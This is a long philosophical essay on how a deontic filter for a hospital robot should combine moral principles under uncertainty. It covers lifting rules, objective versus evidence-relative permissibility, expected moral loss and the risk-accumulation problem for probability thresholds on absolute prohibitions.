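Speith is right that the intersection rule disregards probability. It returns the empty set for the robot whether an emergency has probability 0.1 or one in a million. This can be an advantage for shields. Carr and colleagues can build a shield without knowing any probabilities, because they rely on a theorem that whether an agent can stay safe depends only on which states are possible. However, Speith's framework assumes that the probabilities are known and justified, so ignoring them seems wasteful.

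The complaint about ranking is only partly correct, because the filter does use the ranking inside each world state before the rule takes the intersection. But the rule cannot compare a principle that applies in one world state with one that applies in another. This is the only comparison that matters for the robot, because the rescue and battery principles never apply in the same world state.

Overall, the intersection rule seems a sound test of whether an option is certainly permissible, but it gives no guidance when no option passes.

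### Knowing the state without knowing the outcome

So far the robot has lacked a fact about the present. Baum and colleagues observe that even complete knowledge of the present may not be enough, because the filter might also need information about what the options would actually lead to.

The robot's principles mostly avoid this problem. The rescue principle depends on priority and energy, so it requires the robot to attempt a resuscitation whether or not the attempt would succeed. But suppose the hospital adds a rule against waking patients at night, and the robot's wheels wake a light sleeper next to the corridor on three trips out of ten. The robot knows where everyone is and who is asleep, but it does not know whether a given trip will wake anyone.

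Speith allows that such uncertainty may come from real indeterminacy in the world or from variables that the model omits. If waking depends on how deeply the patient is sleeping, the designer can add that variable to ω, and the robot is again uncertain only about the world state. If waking is a matter of chance, there is no variable to add. PhilPapers' *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism* explains that each act has only one possible outcome if determinism is true, but otherwise may have only a probability distribution over outcomes.

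Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that in chancy cases there is no truth about how an unperformed act would have turned out. If you had tossed a coin, it might have landed heads and it might have landed tails, so it is not true that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. Hájek imagines a psychopath who considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that heads sets it off. If he connected it, billions of people might die, but it is not true that they would. A theory that considers only what would happen therefore gives no grounds for objecting to the act. Hájek's main target is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but he thinks the problem extends to other moral theories.

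A small difference in the wording of a deontic filter can decide whether an action is permissible. Suppose it is neither true that a trip would wake a sleeping patient nor true that it would wake nobody. A rule that excludes options that would wake someone does not exclude the trip, but a rule that permits only options that would wake nobody does. Under the second rule, the permissible set is empty whenever every route passes a light sleeper.

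Determinism would not entirely solve this. Hájek borrows an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which the exact force of a spin determines whether a wheel of fortune stops on red or black. "If you had spun the wheel" does not specify the force, so there is still no fact about which colour would have come up. Similarly, "Answer" does not specify the robot's exact speed and path. Speith requires options to be maximally specific, which would solve the problem in principle, but the options in {Answer, Charge} are far less specific than that, and no real robot controls its movements so precisely.

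A better solution is to write principles about probabilities, such as one that permits only options with at most a 5% chance of waking someone. The designer has to choose the threshold, but the filter can use this principle like any other. In the framework, the probability of each outcome is a function of the world state and the option, so the principle is still a function from world states to sets of options.

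Vagueness can also leave permissibility unsettled when the agent knows all the relevant facts. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes someone who remembers exactly what they said to a friend at a party about voting for her. The words were ambiguous and the speaker was fairly drunk, so it was a borderline case of promising. If the speaker ought to vote for her only if they promised, no further investigation will settle whether they ought to. The filter requires every world state either to satisfy a principle's condition or not, so a designer who wrote a principle about promises would have to draw a sharp line between promising and not promising.

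### The number of worlds

Even a satisfactory lifting rule might be too slow to use. If the robot does not know the variables from k + 1 to n, and variable i has |D_i| possible values, then

|Ω_θ| ≤ |D_{k+1}| × … × |D_n|.

Twenty unknown yes-or-no variables give 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible world states, and thirty give more than a billion. In Speith's version of the ward, one request could be any of 34 combinations, so three waiting requests give 34³ = 39,304. Speith's algorithm goes through every possible world state, every principle that applies in it and every option that the principle permits, and he expects it to run slowly.

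Baum and colleagues note that dependence between variables can reduce the number of combinations of values by ruling some out. But a variable such as temperature may have infinitely many values, which makes it impossible to list every combination. They suggest heuristics that keep only the most probable or most important cases.

Keeping only the most probable world states is risky. Suppose three requests are waiting, each with the probabilities of the running example and independent of the others. The most probable world states that include an emergency have one emergency and two trivial tasks, and each possible order has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A robot that dropped every world state with a probability below 0.04 would therefore drop every one that includes an emergency, even though the probability of at least one emergency is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

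Grouping world states that the principles treat alike is safer, because the filter's result depends only on which principles apply. With m principles there are at most 2^m combinations, however many variables the world has, and the robot's two principles produce only three. The time of day and the room temperature make no difference, so the robot need not list their values. A system with thousands of principles would benefit less, and a rule that uses probabilities would still have to add up the probabilities of the states in each group.

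The intersection rule does not require a complete list either. The robot can rule out charging once it finds one possible world state in which charging is impermissible, such as ω_E. Finding such a state can still be hard. Gheerbrant and colleagues report that checking whether an answer is certain is coNP-complete for queries in first-order logic, so no known method finds counterexamples quickly in every case. For simpler queries, including those built without negation from "and", "or" and "there is", a computer can find all the certain answers efficiently by treating each missing value as an ordinary one. Principles with simple conditions might allow similar shortcuts.

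The problem grows when the agent acts repeatedly and has to plan for what it may know later, because it then has to consider sets of states, and n states form 2^n − 1 non-empty sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation by dividing the environment into parts, computing a shield for each and connecting them. One example splits a grid with dangerous squares into four quadrants. The paper reports that the method works in environments a hundred times larger than other leading model-based approaches could handle.

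They also suggest tracking fuel separately from avoiding collisions. The robot's choice between answering and charging depends on both its battery and its patients, so a designer can't separate the two in the same way for that choice.

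## Permissible in fact or permissible on the evidence

All the lifting rules so far combine verdicts about single world states, and none of them requires the robot to answer. Before looking for a better rule, we should ask what the combined verdict is meant to be. Suppose a patient is dying, but the robot drives off to charge because it has good evidence that it is probably needed only for a trivial task. To say whether it acted impermissibly, we need to know whether permissibility depends on the facts or on the robot's evidence.

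An option is objectively permissible if no other option is better in light of all the facts, known or unknown. It is permissible relative to the evidence if no other option is better in light of the agent's evidence, and permissible relative to belief if the agent does not believe that any other option is better. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses "better" broadly, so that an option can be better because it respects people's rights more fully, for example, and not only because it has better consequences. In the framework of Baum and colleagues, an option φ is objectively permissible when φ ∈ Perm_P(ω), where ω is the actual world state.

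Zimmerman separates the three senses with a single case. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint, and she can give him drug A, B or C. Drug A would in fact be best. Jill believes that B would be best, but the evidence available to her indicates C. So she ought to give A objectively, B relative to her beliefs, and C relative to her evidence. Zimmerman reserves the label "subjective" for the belief-relative sense, whereas Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, counts both belief and evidence as parts of an agent's subjective circumstances.

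The belief-relative sense is easier to set aside for a robot than the senses based on the facts or the evidence. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat every call as trivial, although the chance of an emergency is one in ten according to the hospital's records. If the robot therefore always "believes" that charging is best, then by the belief-relative standard it never does wrong by charging. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, lists similar consequences for people. Any act, however vile, would be right if the agent believed it most suitable, and conscientiously investigating what one ought to do would be pointless.

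### The drug case and the miners case

Two cases show that a robot is sometimes wrong to choose the option most likely to be objectively permissible. If the evidence always favoured that option, the choice between the two senses of "permissible" would matter less, because the robot could just aim at objective permissibility as well as it could.

Frank Jackson published the first in 1991. Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011) sets out Zimmerman's version with numbers. Jill knows that drug B would cure John partially and that giving no drug would leave him permanently incurable. She also knows that one of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but on her evidence each has a 50% chance of being the cure. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100.

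| Option | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone agrees that Jill should give drug B. With these values, giving A would be the better choice only if she were more than 93% sure that it was the cure.

The second case is older and goes back to a footnote in Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) made it widely known. Ten miners are trapped, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the shaft the miners are in, all ten survive, but if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and one miner dies.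 If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers should block neither.

If a deontic filter permits only the objectively best option, Jill's permissible set is {A} in one possible world state and {C} in the other. The intersection rule returns the empty set. The union rule, which seemed the most lenient, returns {A, C}, so it permits the two reckless options and excludes B, the sensible one. Adding up the probabilities of the states in which each option is permissible gives 0.5 each for A and C and 0 for B. By that measure, drug B is no better than leaving John untreated.

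### An option known to be objectively wrong

The argument from the drug case has five steps.

1. Given her evidence, Jill ought to give drug B.
2. An option is objectively wrong if some other available option is better in light of all the facts.
3. Jill knows that either A or C would cure John completely, which is better than a partial cure.
4. Therefore, Jill knows that giving B is objectively wrong.
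5. Therefore, what Jill ought to do, given her evidence, is something she knows to be objectively wrong.

The first premise is the argument's main moral assumption. Kolodny and MacFarlane think the corresponding verdict about the miners is obvious and largely independent of one's moral theory. They expect most reasonable deontological and virtue theories to agree with it, though some extreme views might not.

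The third premise sets these cases apart from ordinary ignorance. A review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a contrasting example. Penicillin would cure a patient's annoying but non-fatal condition, but as far as the doctor knows, it might be poison. Objectively the doctor ought to prescribe it, but a cautious doctor who withholds it does not know this, and so does not knowingly do wrong. The hospital robot with only two options is in a similar position, because answering and charging might each turn out to be permissible.

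G. E. Moore, an early defender of the objective view, held that we may be justified in saying that we ought to do something if it is probably best in light of all the facts. This may help the cautious doctor, if the drug is more likely to be poison than a cure. As Kolodny and MacFarlane point out, it can't help with the miners, since the rescuers are certain that leaving both shafts open is not the best option.

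Zimmerman extends the argument to conclude that the objective view is false. He adds the premise that a morally conscientious person never deliberately does what they believe to be wrong overall. A conscientious Jill would give drug B, knowing that it isn't the best option. If the objective view were true and she knew it, she would be deliberately doing wrong, which the premise rules out. The review describes Zimmerman's conscientious agent as someone who "applies a filter" to her options, excluding those she believes she is obliged not to choose. Baum and colleagues want something similar from a machine, but their filter needs the actual world state, whereas Zimmerman's uses the agent's beliefs about her obligations.

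Kolodny and MacFarlane instead conclude that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*", is not generally valid for conditionals about what we ought to do. We want to say that if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block A, and that if they are in shaft B, we ought to block B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that we ought to block A or ought to block B, yet we ought to block neither. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, identifies the failure of modus ponens as one of two features that Kolodny and MacFarlane want any theory of "ought" to explain. The other is that "ought" is relative to a body of information.

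Others keep modus ponens and reject the conditionals. Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, argues that rescuers who block shaft A and happen to save everyone still ought not to have blocked it, because they took an irresponsible risk. Even after learning where the miners were, they should judge that blocking neither shaft would have been the right choice. On this view, "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true only if it means that blocking A would be the best thing to happen.

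Each of the two conditionals, like a deontic filter's verdict, specifies what is permissible in one possible world state. Both solutions therefore suggest a limit on lifting rules, because correct verdicts for every possible world state may not determine what to do when the agent doesn't know which state is actual.

Kolodny and MacFarlane also object to tying "ought" to the agent's own information. If someone who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A", this person seems to be disagreeing with them, not just talking about different evidence. The objection matters less for a filter than for a theory of language, because a robot can run the filter again when its knowledge state changes, as when a nurse tells it that a call is an emergency. But the objection suggests that people will still judge the robot by facts it did not have.

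### Objectivist replies

The traditional reply, also due to Moore, separates wrongness from blame. Graham illustrates it with Chen, who flips a light switch to help a friend look for a wallet. Contrary to all her evidence, the switch is wired to a bomb that kills twenty people. An objectivist says that flipping the switch was wrong but that Chen is blameless. She would have been blameworthy for not flipping it, since as far as she could tell she would have been refusing to help when helping would burden no one. Graham thinks blameless wrongdoing is common. For example, someone who takes another person's identical coat by honest mistake wrongs the owner.

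Zimmerman calls this reply powerful but thinks that cases like Jackson's defeat it. In one of his own cases, a doctor driving to a patient can take one of three routes. Route A takes 30 minutes. Of routes B and C, one takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours, but the doctor does not know which is which. Route B is the fast one, so the objective view requires the doctor to take it. But surely the doctor ought to take route A. If the doctor instead tossed a coin, took B and arrived early, the patient could reasonably be angry on finding out, and Zimmerman thinks the patient would have been wronged.

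Blameless wrongdoing seems to fit Chen better than Jill. Chen has an excuse because she doesn't know that flipping the switch is wrong. Jill knows that giving B is objectively wrong and doesn't know only which alternative is right. An objectivist can still call Jill blameless, but has to explain why a good doctor would knowingly choose a wrong act.

Graham offered such an explanation in 2010, which Smith reports and criticises in *Moral Decision Guides* (2022). Killing John would be a much more serious wrong than curing him only partially, so a conscientious person accepts the certainty of the lesser wrong to avoid a 50% risk of the greater one. The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* suggests a similar reply, that conscientious people avoid known wrongs because they can usually find an option that isn't wrong, whereas Jill cannot.

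When Graham agrees that Jill "ought" to give B, he means a pragmatic "ought", about suitable means to her goals. Smith objects that we would say the same of a Jill who did not care about morality. In later work, Graham refers instead to the goals that Jill ideally ought to have. Smith replies that these are moral goals, so the "ought" is still moral. She prefers a two-level theory, in which principles determine what is objectively right and decision guides serve agents who cannot tell what the principles require.

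Zimmerman rejects any answer with more than one "ought". If you tell Jill that she objectively ought to give one drug and subjectively ought to give another, she will ask which "ought" to act on. This is a reasonable complaint about advice, but Smith's theory has an answer, since it includes decision guides that agents use when they cannot act on the principles.

Zimmerman's premise about conscientiousness is weaker than it looks, for two reasons given in Smith's 2011 paper. One is that Zimmerman forbids a conscientious person to do what they believe to be wrong but allows them to do what is very probably wrong. Suppose Jill's philosophical evidence makes it 99.998% likely that the objective view is correct. She should still give drug B, although it is then 99.998% likely to be wrong. It's hard to see why certainty that an act is wrong should rule it out when a 99.998% probability does not.

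The other objection is that the same argument works against Zimmerman's own view, which says one ought to choose the option with the best prospects given the evidence. Harry, a physician, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose one of two treatments. Any of the three options might cure it, but at worst the patient loses the use of a foot with no treatment, the left hand with one treatment, or the right hand with the other. Harry has no probabilities for these outcomes, and a reliable colleague tells him only that giving no treatment does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still give no treatment, to avoid the risk to the patient's hands. If so, Harry would knowingly do what is wrong on Zimmerman's view.

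According to the review, Zimmerman accepted this verdict and revised the view so that obligations depend only on the evidence the agent has used. Oddly, this means that when an agent reflects for another minute and changes their mind, their obligation changes too, and they have not discovered what they ought to have done all along. The distinction between evidence an agent has and evidence it has used is still useful for a robot with limited computing time, because its records may imply a probability that it has no time to calculate, and a filter can't use a probability that hasn't been calculated.

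*Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* also rejects the premise, arguing that a conscientious agent facing fundamental moral uncertainty can rationally choose an option that is guaranteed to be wrong. So I don't think the drug case refutes objectivism about wrongness. The five-step argument still holds because it does not use the disputed premise. Graham, Smith and Zimmerman would all have Jill give drug B, and a filter meant to guide action must be able to let that option through.

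### The case for objective principles

Baum and colleagues make the framework's principles objective because laws and social norms take that form, because it makes sense to define ideal behaviour before approximating it, and because moral philosophers often understand principles this way. Spelman supports the last point in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, observing that philosophers have traditionally formulated consequentialism, Kantianism and virtue ethics as versions of objectivism.

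The first reason is only partly right. In an example that Zimmerman takes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, a driver is coming out of a side road. On the objective view, the driver has to slow down only if there is traffic on the main road. But a stop sign applies whether or not anything is coming. Drivers often can't tell whether there is traffic, so the rule depends on the sign, which they can see. In the framework this is still an objective principle, since it depends only on the world state. It avoids the problem of uncertainty because someone weighed the risks beforehand and wrote a rule about something observable. Hospitals could do the same with a rule such as "answer every call from a patient with a heart condition".

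The objective reading also seems natural for some norms. If you borrow a friend's book and promise to return it by Friday, your friend would probably say that you owe them the book. Zimmerman holds that you owe them only whatever gives the best prospect of returning it, and that they have no right to more. The review points out that, on this view, an innocent defendant has no right to be acquitted if a prosecutor acting in good faith presents a compelling case against them. Similarly, a patient in cardiac arrest would have no right to have the robot come if its evidence favoured doing something else. Many patients and courts would want to say that the robot failed the patient, even if nobody was to blame. Objective principles are useful for recording such failures.

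The second reason, that we should define the ideal first, is more vulnerable to Jackson's case. Approximating an ideal suggests getting as close to it as possible, for instance by choosing the option most likely to be ideal. Drug B has no chance of being ideal. Baum and colleagues warn that a system with incomplete information will sometimes behave suboptimally, but they present this as an unfortunate effect of ignorance. In Jill's case, deliberately choosing a suboptimal drug is the correct response to ignorance.

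Andrić's interpretation of the miners case suggests how to keep part of the idea. He regards saving all ten miners as an ideal, but not one that the rescuers may strive for. An account of the ideal can still guide them if it includes how far each alternative falls short, information that a permissible set lacks. For example, losing one miner is much closer to the ideal than losing all ten.

### The nurse option

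Suppose the robot has a third option, paging a nurse, so that Φ = {Answer, Charge, Page}. The robot knows where the nurse is. The rescue principle still permits only answering, and the battery principle only charging. A third principle, ranked below both, forbids paging a nurse for a task the robot has enough energy to do itself. The permissible sets are the same as before: {Answer} in ω_E, {Answer, Charge} in ω_M and {Charge} in ω_T. Paging is impermissible in every possible world state, so this case is now like Jill's.

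We can compare the options by giving each one a moral loss in each world state, a number that measures how much worse it is than what the principles permit in that state. Permissible options have a loss of 0. These losses are separate from the earlier utilities, which measured how well an option served the robot's own goal. Like the probabilities, the losses are made up for illustration.

| World state | Probability | Answer | Charge | Page, nurse near | Page, nurse far |
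|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω_E (emergency) | 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| ω_M (medium task) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ω_T (trivial task) | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss | | 6 | 10 | 1.4 | 10.4 |

Leaving an emergency unanswered carries a loss of 100. Paging a nurse in an emergency carries a loss of 5 if the nurse is nearby and arrives only slightly later than the robot would, and 95 if the nurse is distant and probably arrives too late. Interrupting a nurse for a lesser task carries a loss of 1, and stranding the robot for a trivial task carries a loss of 10. The expected loss of paging a nearby nurse is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, the lowest of the three options. For a distant nurse it is 0.1 × 95 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 10.4, the highest of the three, and the robot should answer.

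If a lifting rule's only inputs are the permissible set in each possible world state and the probabilities of those states, it returns the same result whether the nurse is near or far, because those inputs don't change. But the robot should page the nurse in one case and answer in the other, so no such rule can give both verdicts. This includes the intersection, union and most-probable-world rules, and any more sophisticated rule with the same inputs.

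Adding the ranking of the principles would not help, since the same principles apply in the same world states in both cases. A complete ranking of the options in each world state would not help either, because the rankings in all three states are also the same in both cases. In ω_E, for example, the order from best to worst is answer, page, charge, whether paging costs 5 or 95. The option orderings that Baum and colleagues used in 2019 therefore also contain too little information, even with probabilities added.

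Allan Gibbard made the underlying point earlier, in a passage Kolodny and MacFarlane quote. Objective "oughts" show only how sure alternatives rank, whereas a choice under uncertainty also depends on how large the differences between them are. In the example, a driver approaches a blind junction on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so in light of all the facts the driver very probably ought to speed through, but the risk of a collision makes doing so unjustified. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, although the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. Similarly, Zimmerman notes that if arriving in 25 minutes instead of 30 were a matter of life and death, the doctor choosing among the three routes ought to gamble on B or C.

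### What the argument assumes

The calculation assumes that someone can put moral losses on a common scale, so that a delay in a resuscitation is comparable with a robot stranded after tidying a room. It also assumes that minimising expected loss is the right way to combine them. But the conclusion requires only that the robot should page a nurse who is next door and should not page one who is too far away to help. Anyone who accepts those two judgements, for whatever reason, must accept that permissible sets and probabilities are not enough. The exact numbers matter little. If paging in an emergency has a loss of x, paging has a lower expected loss than answering whenever 0.1x + 0.9 < 6, or x < 51.

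A deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, may distrust any common scale. According to the review, Zimmerman's view requires outcomes to have comparable moral values that do not depend on which acts are permissible. Some deontological theories do not meet this requirement. The reviewer regards the book as a challenge to defenders of these theories, who need to describe a position that gives defensible verdicts in Jackson's cases without such values.

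Zimmerman tries to win over deontologists by starting from duties such as keeping promises. Suppose you promised to return a book in as good a condition as you can. One delivery service will return it in fairly good condition. Of two others, one will return it in somewhat better condition and the other will mangle it, but you do not know which is which. You ought to use the first service, even though you know that one of the others would do better. To reach this conclusion, you have to judge how badly each result would fall short of the promise, but you do not have to believe that only consequences matter. The robot has a harder task, because it has to compare how far it would fall short of different duties, not just one.

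One could reply that the permissible sets differ between the two cases. If the point of the rescue principle is to get help to the patient in time, paging a nurse satisfies it only when the nurse is nearby. A designer could extend this idea and permit every option with a loss of at most 5. Paging a nearby nurse would then be permissible in all three world states, and the intersection rule would return {Page}. But the robot would also be free to page the nurse when it could get there sooner itself and knew that the patient needed resuscitating. With a distant nurse, the intersection would be empty again. The designer also has to know the sizes of the losses to choose the cut-off, so this method builds the comparison of losses into the principles instead of avoiding it.

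A deontologist could also hold that rescue has absolute priority, so the robot must answer if there is any chance of an emergency, however close the nurse is. This view contradicts the verdict about the nearby nurse, and it depends on how absolute prohibitions apply to risks.

The most promising response is to write principles directly about the evidence, such as "if an emergency is possible and a nurse is within a minute's walk, page the nurse". The argument does not apply to such principles, because they already take the knowledge state as input and do not need to be lifted. The framework already allows principles that depend on probabilities. But someone still has to decide that one minute is close enough and ten minutes is not, and make similar decisions for every other kind of uncertainty the robot might face. With a loss table, the robot could derive these verdicts from expected losses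 or, without exact probabilities, from the worst loss each option could bring.

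## Probability thresholds for moral rules

Speith's framework already allows subjective principles, which apply when their condition is probable enough given the robot's evidence. An example is "if there is at least a 5% chance of an emergency, only answering is permissible." The robot can follow this rule without knowing the task. Speith says little about subjective principles and concentrates on objective ones, but if every principle were subjective, the deontic filter would be defined for every knowledge state.

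### Two versions of a subjective principle

Speith's first version keeps a principle's condition, c_ψ, and adds an application threshold, ε, between 0 and 1. The probability of the condition is the sum of the probabilities of the world states that satisfy it:

P(c_ψ | θ) = Σ_{ω ∈ c_ψ} P(ω | θ).

The principle applies if and only if P(c_ψ | θ) ≥ ε. Speith writes the principle as a function of a world state and a threshold, ψ : Ω × [0, 1] → 2^Φ. This notation is slightly misleading because whether the principle applies depends on θ, not on which state in Ω_θ is actual.

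In the second version, the principle applies when a single variable i has the value x with high enough probability, P_i(x | θ) ≥ ε. Speith's example is a principle that should apply when there is a chance that a patient is dying. It needs only the yes-or-no variable "patient is dying", so the robot can ignore the rest of the world state. For one waiting request, the two versions give the same result.

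The filter then works as before, using only the principles whose conditions reach their probability thresholds. In the running example, the rescue principle's condition has a probability of 0.1, and the battery principle's condition has a probability of 0.6.

| Threshold for both principles | Principles that apply | Permissible set |
|---|---|---|
| ε ≤ 0.1 | Rescue, Battery | {Answer} |
| 0.1 < ε ≤ 0.6 | Battery | {Charge} |
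| ε > 0.6 | None | {Answer, Charge} |

With ε = 0.05, both principles apply, and the robot must answer because the rescue principle ranks higher. With ε = 0.2, it must charge. The ranking, which made no difference when the principles were objective, now decides the case, so thresholds allow a comparison that was impossible under the intersection rule.

Each principle can have its own threshold. Suppose a call has probability 0.03 of being an emergency, 0.9 of being a medium task (medicine) and 0.07 of being trivial. If ε = 0.05 for both principles, only the battery principle applies, and the robot is forbidden to answer a call that is very probably about medicine. If the threshold is 0.05 for rescue and 0.5 for the battery, neither principle applies and the robot is permitted to answer.

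The first version adds up the probabilities of world states, so describing the states in more detail does not change the result, but dividing up the principles can. Suppose a designer replaces the rescue principle with separate ones for cardiac arrest, choking and severe bleeding, which have probabilities 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. These would give the same verdicts as the original if they were objective principles, but as subjective principles with ε = 0.05, none of them applies, and the robot must charge.

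Speith includes subjective principles mainly for speed. A robot can apply them "more easily" than objective ones, which helps when it has no time to examine every possible world state. It can stop adding probabilities as soon as the total reaches ε.

### How thresholds can break liveness

The liveness axiom covers one world state at a time. If a designer ranks the rescue and battery principles equally, the axiom still holds, because no request has both high and low priority. But with ε = 0.05, both principles apply in the robot's knowledge state, and {Answer} ∩ {Charge} is empty.

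High thresholds prevent equally ranked principles from jointly ruling out every option. Suppose k such principles permit no option in common. By the axiom, no world state satisfies all k of their conditions. Each state therefore satisfies at most k − 1, so the probabilities of the conditions add up to at most k − 1, and at least one probability is at most (k − 1)/k. If every threshold in a class of k principles is above (k − 1)/k, they can never all apply when they conflict, and the same holds for any smaller group of them. The bound is 0.5 for two principles and 0.9 for ten. Thresholds that guarantee liveness are too high for emergencies, where a rescue principle that required 90% certainty would be of little use.

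A designer can instead put only one principle in each class. The filter then returns the actions that the highest-ranked applicable principle permits, so it always returns at least one action as long as each principle permits one. However, a top-ranked principle with a low threshold will override every other principle whenever its condition is even slightly likely.

### The argument against absolute prohibitions

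A prohibition is absolute if no amount of good can justify breaking it. The deontic filter treats its principles as absolute relative to the robot's goal. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) recommends training AI systems with absolute constraints, partly as a guardrail. A system that tries to commit mass murder is more likely to have the wrong goals than to have correctly calculated that this maximises expected value.

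In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue that absolute prohibitions cannot deal with risk. They consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save the ten only by shooting the skier. Your moral theory tells you to kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them innocently. You do not know whether the skier means to kill anyone.

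The argument needs a second skier, on another path, who threatens another ten people. Each skier has the same probability of being innocent, independent of the other. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives a full account of this case.

1. The theory has to give a verdict when an act has some probability p, between 0 and 1, of killing an innocent person.
2. It cannot forbid every act with p > 0, because almost every act carries some such risk.
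3. It cannot forbid only acts with p = 1, because almost nothing is that certain and the prohibition would hardly ever apply.
4. So it must forbid acts for which p is above some threshold t. Say that t = 0.1.
5. If each skier has a probability of 0.08 of being innocent, you may shoot either one, whatever you do about the other.
6. Shooting both has a probability of 1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15 of killing at least one innocent person, so you may not shoot both.
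7. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, then it is permissible to do both.
8. Steps 5 to 7 are inconsistent, so the theory has no acceptable rule for risk.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, defends the same argument against any theory on which one kind of reason outweighs any amount of another. He supports step 2 by arguing that whatever you do might break a promise you have forgotten. If breaking a promise is absolutely wrong and any risk of it counts, then no action is permissible.

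The words "whether or not" in step 7 rule out an apparent counterexample. Huemer imagines a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but that explodes if you cut both. Cutting either wire alone is permissible, but cutting both is not. Step 7 does not apply here because cutting the red wire is not permissible if you also cut the blue one. The two shootings do not interact in this way.

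Huemer prefers an example about criminal trials, since many absolutists would allow you to kill an innocent person who threatens others. Suppose it is always wrong to punish someone you know to be innocent. A court that convicts without certainty will almost surely punish some innocent people over enough trials, even if the evidence in each trial is excellent.

Jackson and Smith also consider a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet. This single act carries a 15% risk, so the threshold forbids it, and the marksman would apparently have to use two bullets.

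### The accumulation problem on the ward

The rescue principle has the same difficulty. Suppose its threshold is 0.05 and a call has a 0.04 probability of being an emergency. The principle does not apply, so the robot may ignore the call and recharge. If two such independent calls are waiting, the probability that at least one is an emergency is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above the threshold.

The choice between Speith's two versions can now decide whether the robot may leave to charge. In one version, a principle concerns a single variable, here the task behind one request. Each call has a 0.04 probability of being an emergency, which is below the threshold, so the principle does not apply to either. In the other version, a principle concerns whole world states and can have the condition "at least one waiting request is an emergency". The probability of that condition reaches the threshold,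 so the robot may not charge. The case resembles the single-bullet example because one trip to the charger ignores both patients.

Neither version accounts for calls that arrive one after another, because the condition covers only the calls currently in the queue. Over twenty such calls, the chance of ignoring at least one emergency is 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56. If twenty came every day, the robot could follow its rule and would still ignore an emergency on more than half of all days.

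With duties to help, a threshold can also create the reverse inconsistency, in which two acts are each wrong alone but right together. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who believes that an artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief, provided its probability is above a threshold. Two artists each need $10,000, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold. Funding either artist alone is a mistake, but funding both is the best use of the money because the chance of getting at least one masterpiece is then above the threshold.

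### Counting the risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that a threshold creates no dilemma if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to an 8% risk that you are shooting an innocent person, but shooting someone else as well gives that skier no further objection. The 15% is the risk that at least one skier is innocent, and no single person bears that risk.

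This way of thinking about patients' rights works for twenty calls from twenty people, but Huemer observes that risks to the same person still accumulate. The ward has at most three patients, so at least one made seven or more of the calls. That patient's risk of being ignored in an emergency is at least 1 − 0.96⁷ ≈ 0.25, five times the threshold.

Huemer's more serious objection is that a limit on each person's risk favours spreading risk over many people. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a just war in one of two ways, either of which would save many more lives than it takes. Shooting one man carries a 10.1% risk that he is an innocent non-combatant. Destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, is certain to kill a million innocent people, but exposes each inhabitant of the ten cities to a risk of only 10%. The rule forbids the shooting and allows the bombing. A hospital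 that used such a rule would need a second rule for the total number of patients harmed.

Tarsney counts Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) as another defence of a threshold. Barrington's *Deontological Decision Theory* (2022) groups both defences with proposals to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Ignoring them helps with a single small risk, but a risk that is small enough to ignore once may be too large to ignore when it is taken every day.

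### Counting choices

Tarsney's own solution is to apply the threshold only to single choices. If each of two choices is permissible, logic may imply that doing both is permissible, but the agent does not compare the risk of the pair with t. Deontologists evaluate each choice separately because they generally refuse to trade one violation for another. For example, they would not tell a lie now even to prevent themselves from telling five equally wrong lies later.

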